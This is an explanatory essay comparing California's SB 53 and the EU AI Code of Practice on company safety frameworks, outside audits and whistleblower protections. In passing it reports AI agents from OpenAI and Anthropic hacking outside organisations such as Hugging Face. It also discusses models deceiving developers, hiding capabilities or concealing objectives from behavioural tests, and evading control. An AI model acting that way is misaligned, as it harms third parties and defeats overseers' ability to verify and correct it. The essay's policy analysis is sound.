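# Company-written safety frameworks as regulation: California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

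## What California and the EU ask companies to write, and who reads it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems on its own. The leading developers first published these documents voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have since given them legal weight. Both let a company write its own safety rules and then hold it to them.

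Much therefore depends on the company's safety culture (the Code's term is "risk culture"), meaning the shared habits and incentives that determine how its employees treat risk in practice. Outsiders want to judge this culture because employees have to carry out the framework. For example, a company may promise to test each model for hacking ability before release, but its employees decide whether testers get enough time and whether to delay a launch over an awkward result. No customers and very few regulators see those employees at work.

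### Where the rules came from and whom they cover

California's first attempt was much stricter. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In a message to lawmakers, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, he warned of "a false sense of security" because the bill dealt only with the most advanced models. (SB 53 has the same limit.) Newsom then convened a group of researchers, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its principles on the motto "trust but verify". SB 53 followed within months, without SB 1047's audit, kill switch and liability provisions. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according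 to the law firm Goodwin's briefing, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The statute, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers have to write a framework, meaning those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report at each release. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will review these definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions directly.

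The European rules also rest on a statute, the EU AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (large-scale harm from the most capable models) to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that detail how to meet these obligations. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and sets no minimum revenue. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

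Signing the EU Code of Practice is voluntary. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list. The total somewhat overstates the safety chapter's reach, because the Commission considers that chapter relevant only to a small number of providers with the most advanced models, and several of the 21 probably have much less advanced ones.

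A signatory can point to its adherence to the Code when the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, asks how it complies with the Act. The Commission also offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the chapter's text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its first objective that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signature shows that a company has accepted a method, but not that it follows the method or that the method is enough. Companies that don't sign are still subject to the Act and have to show compliance some other way.

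### What goes into a framework

Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
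3. applying safeguards on the basis of those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering;
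8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that all this happens;
10. managing risks from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

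A developer must write about all ten topics, but it decides what to say about each. A company that sets a very high danger threshold has still described its approach to thresholds. SB 53 itself does not require a developer to hold back a model it finds dangerous. That requirement exists only if the developer includes it in its framework.

The Code's Measures 1.1 and 4.1 specify the content in more detail. For each systemic risk, the signatory normally defines measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, with at least one tier above anything the model has reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and explains why using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. It also forecasts when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached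 so far. Finally, it states who is responsible for each part of the work and whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on decisions to go ahead.

Suppose a company sets two tiers for hacking, a lower one for models that can exploit known flaws and a higher one for models that can find and exploit new flaws unaided. Its current model has reached the lower tier. The framework must then explain why that is acceptable, outline the safeguards that the higher tier would require, and estimate when the company will reach it, perhaps as a range of dates. Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This rule can require a company to stop, but the company chooses the criteria that trigger it.

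| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Danger levels | Thresholds of the developer's choosing; tiers optional | Measurable tiers for each risk, at least one not yet reached |
| Decision to proceed | Describe how the company reviews tests and safeguards | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
| Forecasts | None | Estimated timing of the next tier, with reasons |
| Responsibilities | Describe internal governance | Say who manages, monitors and oversees risk |
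| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
| Changes | Publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Changelog with reasons; AI Office gets the new version within five business days |
| What the public gets | The framework, with redactions | A summary, if necessary for assessing or reducing risk |
| What the regulator gets | The published version | The unredacted framework |

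Companies can loosen their frameworks in both places. In California, a developer can weaken a safeguard and remain in full compliance if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The protection is the potential embarrassment of having to justify the change publicly. The Code adds a check on behaviour by having signatories record, at each review, any instances in which they failed to follow their framework, and why. That record would probably be one of the most useful things for an outsider to read, but Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office automatic access only to the framework and its updates, with no mention of the review.

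### Who gets to read it

The two systems differ most in who reads the framework. In California, the main reader is the public. A developer may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow. It must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to give that text to the state routinely.

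In the EU, the main reader is the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they remove security details and sensitive commercial information. Signatories initially decide what is necessary.

For a company that operates in both places, California's rule fills part of the European gap, because people in Europe can also read a framework posted on a public website. This holds only if the company writes one document to meet both sets of requirements. Neither text forbids it from publishing a brief framework that covers the ten Californian topics and sending the AI Office a more detailed one.

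SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and other steps they took under the framework. Developers can include all of this in the "system card" that companies already tend to publish with a model. Large developers also send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

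The Code's counterpart, the Model Report, is much more detailed and goes to the AI Office. In it, the company gives a detailed justification for accepting the risks and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. The company also includes all evaluation results that bear on the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use these samples to check what the model did instead of relying on the company's score. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company submits an interim version. Signatories generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

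### When a company breaks its own rules

SB 53 penalises large frontier developers for not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting an incident, or not complying with their own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A good-faith exception covers misleading statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, but not the other violations, so a company that breaks its own framework because it honestly misread it cannot use this defence.

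The Code is voluntary, so European penalties are for violations of the AI Act. A signatory that ignores its framework loses its chosen way of showing compliance, and the Commission can then examine whether it has violated the Act. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the Commission's powers by article: demanding documents and information (91), evaluating models (92), ordering corrective measures (93) and imposing fines (101). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure sets the limit, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation, though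 one release could involve several violations.

The AI Office used the first of these powers within the month, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests included extra questions under Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents such providers before the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests to the news site Euractiv but did not name the recipients. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

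By mid-October it was publicly known that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about two incidents that summer in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations may open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

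The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, though legal experts had doubted in October that the Act reaches that far. Signatories of the Code have accepted that risk assessment covers development before a model goes on sale, but the Commission may be unable to punish them for breaking that commitment.

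California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the same hack, in which the company's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The suit followed an investigation that included a California Department of Justice subpoena in September. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of $2,500 per violation, but does not list SB 53. One reason may be that the state wants court orders to change business practices more than it wants SB 53's capped fine, but that is a guess.

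### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The clearest public accusation that a company broke its own framework came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says there was no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune).

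OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to guard against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have launched the model without them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts.

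Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, so OpenAI could not prove that the new one lacked autonomy. It also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have cleared it up before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

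The correct reading depends on a few words of OpenAI's own drafting. OpenAI wrote a rule it now calls ambiguous, and applied the reading that allowed the launch to go ahead without the extra safeguards. If that reading is wrong, good faith does not excuse the breach, though it might protect the company's statement to Fortune that it was "confident" of its compliance. SB 53 requires a company that changes its framework to publish the change and a justification, but only if the change is a "material modification", a term the statute does not define. A company that explains in a system card what its framework meant all along, as OpenAI did, may therefore be clarifying the framework or amending it.

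The episode does support publishing frameworks. A small outside group could compare a company's promise with its launch within days, which it could not have done if only a regulator had received the framework.

### Are self-written rules worth having?

Singer and colleagues make the fullest case for them in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank: Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, start from a dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong policies, while waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 eases the dilemma, in their view, by producing evidence on which later rules can rest. The companies hold much of the expertise, so they design the practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. The rules can then change as the science does. Singer and colleagues do not regard SB 53 as sufficient: California,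 they write, will need stronger evaluation of models and fuller information about serious incidents. (The state proposed stricter rules eight days after their report appeared.)

Several people behind the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in its conclusions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen went to Cal OES, which receives the companies' confidential reports. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter. The report discloses the job moves. None of this refutes the argument, but the case for trusting companies comes partly from people who now work for them.

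Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, objects that SB 53's minimum requirement is "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and change it as needed. A company can comply with weak promises, and it may have reason to keep them vague, since the Attorney General can sue over a precise commitment but not a vague one. Publication puts some pressure on companies to promise more, because critics and rivals can see who promised less, but it is unclear how strong that pressure is. The Code is less open to this objection because its signatories have to use state-of-the-art methods and justify their tiers to an office that can disagree with them.

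In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group notes that Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

The text of the statute supports the group's claim. SB 53 gives Cal OES reports to review but no power to inspect a company or test a model. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but the one OpenAI received came after a widely reported hack. On this point Carnegie's description fits the EU better than California, because the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself before anything has gone wrong. But the AI Office does not have to publish its findings, so outsiders may never see the evidence that Singer and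 colleagues hope for.

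## How outside assessors are used

An outside assessor can test a company's models or audit the company itself. Testing shows what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Auditing shows whether the company follows its own procedures, such as whether it ran the tests it promised in its framework and acted on the results. A company can do well on one and badly on the other. If a company promises testers four weeks before each launch, testing the finished model won't show whether they got that time.

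### The audit that California dropped

SB 53 requires neither kind of assessment. A large frontier developer only has to describe its approach to third parties in its framework and summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in each transparency report, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. A company that used no outsiders can probably comply by saying so. The statute doesn't define a third-party evaluator, so a company could count a contractor that gets most of its income from that company.

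SB 53 makes outside testing easier in one respect. Giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a company can share an unreleased model with testers without first publishing a transparency report.

An earlier draft of SB 53 went much further, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill on AI auditors. The draft would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether the developer was following its own safety protocol. The auditor would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary for the job, and the Attorney General would have received the results.

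The committee reports no reason from SB 53's author for the change. It notes that legislators also removed audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and health-care AI, and that California had enacted no such requirement by July 2026. As a possible explanation, it quotes a letter from four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. They wrote that auditors need credentials, common standards and consequences for misconduct before anyone can rely on them, and that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. This is plausible, but groups that oppose an auditing bill have an interest in blaming a shortage of auditors.

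Illinois's governor signed a law in July 2026 that requires annual third-party audits of major frontier developers, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The law largely mirrors SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold, so it probably covers the same companies. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, auditors must say whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. They must also assess its internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power. State officials can read the audit reports, and the developer publishes a high-level summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

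### What the EU Code requires

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test a model for each full risk assessment. Signatories must carry out such an assessment at least before a model goes on the market. The external evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. They also need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

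A test can be nearly useless if evaluators have poor access to the model, so Appendix 3.4 lists what they should receive. Where appropriate, they get the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer), its written reasoning, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. If a model refuses every dangerous request, evaluators learn little about what it could do if someone removed the refusals. Evaluators also get relevant training data, past test results, computing power and engineering help. The company must not store or analyse their test runs without express permission, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions.

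The Code gives 20 business days or more as an example of a testing period that should suit most risks and testing methods, but it sets no fixed minimum. A company that allowed ten days would probably have to explain why that was enough.

One of the two exemptions lets a company skip outside testing for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment, but a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify, so outsiders may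 never have tested the reference model. The exemption should mainly help companies release smaller or cheaper models, since a new flagship will usually beat its predecessor on benchmarks.

A company is also exempt if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. It has to search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The exemption is a sensible response to a real shortage of evaluators. However, the company is the first to judge who is qualified, so one that didn't want outside testers could judge candidates too strictly.

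The AI Office can check for this afterwards. Under Measure 7.4, a company must explain in its Model Report why it chose its outside evaluators or why it was exempt from using any. The company also includes any available reports by the evaluators, who decide whether to publish their findings. Existing confidentiality agreements still apply, so a restrictive contract might keep part of a report from the AI Office. The company also describes the access and resources it gave the evaluators, or has them tell the AI Office directly. The evaluators' own account would be better evidence, since they know whether they ran out of time.

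The Code is much weaker on auditing the company. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to make someone responsible for assuring its board, or a similar body, that its risk procedures are adequate. This assurance must come from outside the company only "as appropriate", and the measure does not require the signatory to send it to the AI Office. A signatory could therefore have outsiders test every model it releases but never let any outsider check whether its employees follow the framework.

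### A proposal to audit whole companies

To fill this gap, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside experts with deep access to confidential information verify companies' safety and security claims. These auditors would also judge each company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. According to the paper, most outside assessments currently rely on public information and publicly available products. Companies that grant more access usually do so through one-off contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

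They want to examine the whole company mainly because a sound test of one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the rest. A model may pass its tests while the company stores its weights carelessly, or cause harm inside the company without ever being sold. Auditors would therefore read governance records, interview employees and see how the company allocates its computing power, which could show, for instance, whether a safety team received the resources it was promised.

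Audits differ in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels":

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, has them rely less on the company's statements, and looks at risk across the company. The proposal makes it the near-term goal for the leading developers.
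- **AAL-3** would have auditors take still less for granted. It isn't yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

The Code's outside evaluations seem closest to AAL-1, although its access rules are generous on paper.

The proposal treats safety culture as something that changes slowly. Auditors would examine it in depth from time to time, as they would governance. They would review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically. This seems right but incomplete, because culture can also change quickly when a company is racing a competitor to a launch, and an auditor who visited six months earlier would miss the change. The reviews after releases and incidents could catch such changes if they included interviews with employees.

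Independence is difficult because audits are expensive and the company usually pays. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the credits free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. That doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but few nonprofits could afford such an investigation without help from the company under investigation. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and new ways of paying for audits. They also want a body to audit the auditors. (Several of them work for organisations that assess AI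 companies and would gain from more demand for audits.)

In October 2026, METR published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, done with deep access, that found gaps.

### Can tests verify what regulators want to know?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that better testing can verify safety claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. Testers can only observe how the model behaves. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one, so a clean record can't show that the objective is absent.

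Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to verify a claim and the access outside verifiers can get. They judge that better access could close the gap for the EU AI Act's Article 55, but that the tools now in wide use couldn't close it for SB 53. They propose that verifiers also look inside models, for example with linear probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's activations. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

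The argument is sound for a model that hides perfectly, but one that hides imperfectly may slip, and a long series of varied tests gives it many chances to. Clean results are therefore some evidence of safety, though not proof. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that testing can show that a model has a capability. This covers much of what frameworks need, because companies mostly set their danger thresholds by what a model can do. If testers get a model to produce a working cyberattack, they know it has that ability. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have held back. The Code requires evaluators to use techniques that reduce both problems.

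The title also overstates what the rules demand. SB 53 requires a company to describe its methods and summarise its results, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. (Seth and Sankarapu also write that SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's civil penalties, but it has penalties of its own.) Their argument applies better to the Code, which makes every signatory assess the risk of losing control of a model, including through deception. But even the Code only requires the company to find that risk acceptable, not to rule it out.

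Looking inside the model would help, but the results wouldn't be conclusive. Researchers train probes on examples they already know to be deceptive, and a probe that works on those may miss other kinds of deception. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that methods for interpreting a model's internals aren't mature enough to close the gap alone. Their proposal is at least workable under the Code, since evaluators can already receive activations where appropriate, whereas SB 53 gives evaluators no access rights.

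Auditing a company can still work even if its model is hiding something. The company can deceive an auditor too, but it leaves evidence in emails, test logs and employees' memories. An auditor who reads the logs can find out whether a promised test took place.

### What California has added

Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a system for recognising "independent verification organisations", which can assess AI models. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify them. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.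 A check on whether a developer complies with SB 53 seems to fit that definition.

Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who authored SB 813, describes that law's framework as voluntary. The two laws address the business groups' complaint that nobody had settled who may audit, but they don't restore the audit requirement that was removed from SB 53. In the same session, California did require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The law firm also counts California as the third state to adopt a framework for AI auditors, after Connecticut and Virginia, although Newsom's office called the laws the first in the nation.

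On 18 November, the state proposed to make outside assessment mandatory. Its recommendations, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations in consultation with four outside experts and Cal OES. They would change the present arrangement because a verifier could find that a company had kept every promise in its framework and still fallen short of the state's standard.

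They aren't law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, the auditing nonprofit where Brundage works, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

Trade associations had already objected to the September laws, and their objections would apply more strongly to mandatory standards. The Business Software Alliance said that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet warned that companies could face conflicting "best practices" in different states. An earlier version of SB 813 gave the work to a commission of seven, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't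 have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. The enacted law partly meets this concern by putting the Government Operations Agency in charge and having it convene working groups.

The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem, and it is partly circular. Few firms will train auditors until companies have to hire them, and legislators hesitate to require audits while there are few auditors. California chose to build the profession first. The EU requires outside testing but excuses companies that can't find a tester. Illinois requires audits now, "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but such standards hardly exist yet for AI. This requirement will probably produce some poor audits at first, but it will also give auditors a reason to enter the field before 2029.

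The largest developers have been more open to audits than their trade associations have. OpenAI supported both September laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing and for the power to block unsafe releases. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, evaluators would see each developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of where they disagree with it and whether the redactions were appropriate.

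A national law could address the complaint about conflicting state rules. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year to check their compliance and the adequacy of their frameworks. But WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in late September and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

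## How employees can report concerns

Employees see every launch, while an auditor may visit once a year. If managers cut a promised four-week test to one week, the testers know at once. Whether anyone outside the company finds out depends partly on whom the testers can tell without losing their jobs.

### A report under SB 53

SB 53 added a whistleblower chapter to California's Labor Code. It mainly protects covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". AGORA's copy of the statute lists four kinds of incident:

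- unauthorised access to model weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death, injury or property loss;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Suppose a safety evaluator concludes that an unreleased model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. She can report this if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. She doesn't need proof, and the company doesn't have to have broken any law. She can also report a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading public statement about risk or a failure to follow the framework.

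SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a concern to the Attorney General (who runs a hotline), a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She doesn't have to try the company first. But going to a newspaper is risky. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. It also notes that the law doesn't define "federal authority," which may not include members of Congress.

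Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal process for reporting concerns. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, which would make it hard for directors to claim later that they had not been told. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

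An employee can use the internal process if she reports in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her concern. An employee who sends an honest report on thin evidence may therefore have no claim under the new chapter if the company identifies and punishes her. The Institute for Law & AI adds that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify reporters. If a company opens the process only to covered employees, there may be few people who could have sent a given report.

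### If the company retaliates

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for a protected report, or using a policy or contract to prevent one. AI companies have used such contracts. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told a Senate committee that employees stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A contract like that can't stop a covered employee from making a protected report to the Attorney General, though it might still stop her from talking to a journalist.

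If the company fires the evaluator and she sues, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps her because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. She can also ask for a temporary court order, such as one keeping her in her job during the case. When deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up.

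Lawyers disagree about what an employee can win if she sues for retaliation under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that covered employees can seek damages, whereas Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says they are limited to court orders and attorneys' fees. The law's whistleblower chapter mentions only orders and fees, but it preserves remedies under other laws. An employee who reported a violation can therefore probably get damages under older law. One who reported a danger that broke no law has a weaker case for damages, although she could try to argue that her dismissal violated public policy.

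SB 53's fines of up to $1 million don't apply to retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI puts the state penalty for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large frontier developer. A lawsuit and the publicity around it would probably deter a developer more.

It is also unclear what a report would achieve. The Attorney General can sue if the company has violated SB 53, but has no clear mandate to act on a danger that involves no violation of the law. In that case, the office can pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or a state agency.

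### How the EU protects whistleblowers

In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to violations of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026, the same day as the AI Office's enforcement powers. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that confidentiality was the main safeguard before then. However, some reports about product safety, privacy or information security already qualified for protection.

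The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for a website run by the Future of Life Institute, list employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants, board members and former workers. Relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation are also protected. People who report need reasonable cause to believe that their information is true and reveals a violation. They can use the company's own channel or go to a public authority. They can go public if neither acts within the deadline (usually three months), or at once if they reasonably believe there is imminent danger to the public. If the company punishes them, it has to show that the punishment had nothing to do with the report.

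However, a directive takes effect through each country's own law. By July 2025, every member state had adopted such a law, but the Commission hadn't yet confirmed that all of them met the Directive's standards. In 2024, a Commission report had found weaknesses in several countries' laws, including in their measures against retaliation. Member states still had to add the AI Act to these laws, and Koivula and Koch warned that some might be late. An employee's protection since August 2026 may therefore depend on the country.

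The AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Three staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, which Koch founded, supports AI whistleblowers and advised on the tool's policies.

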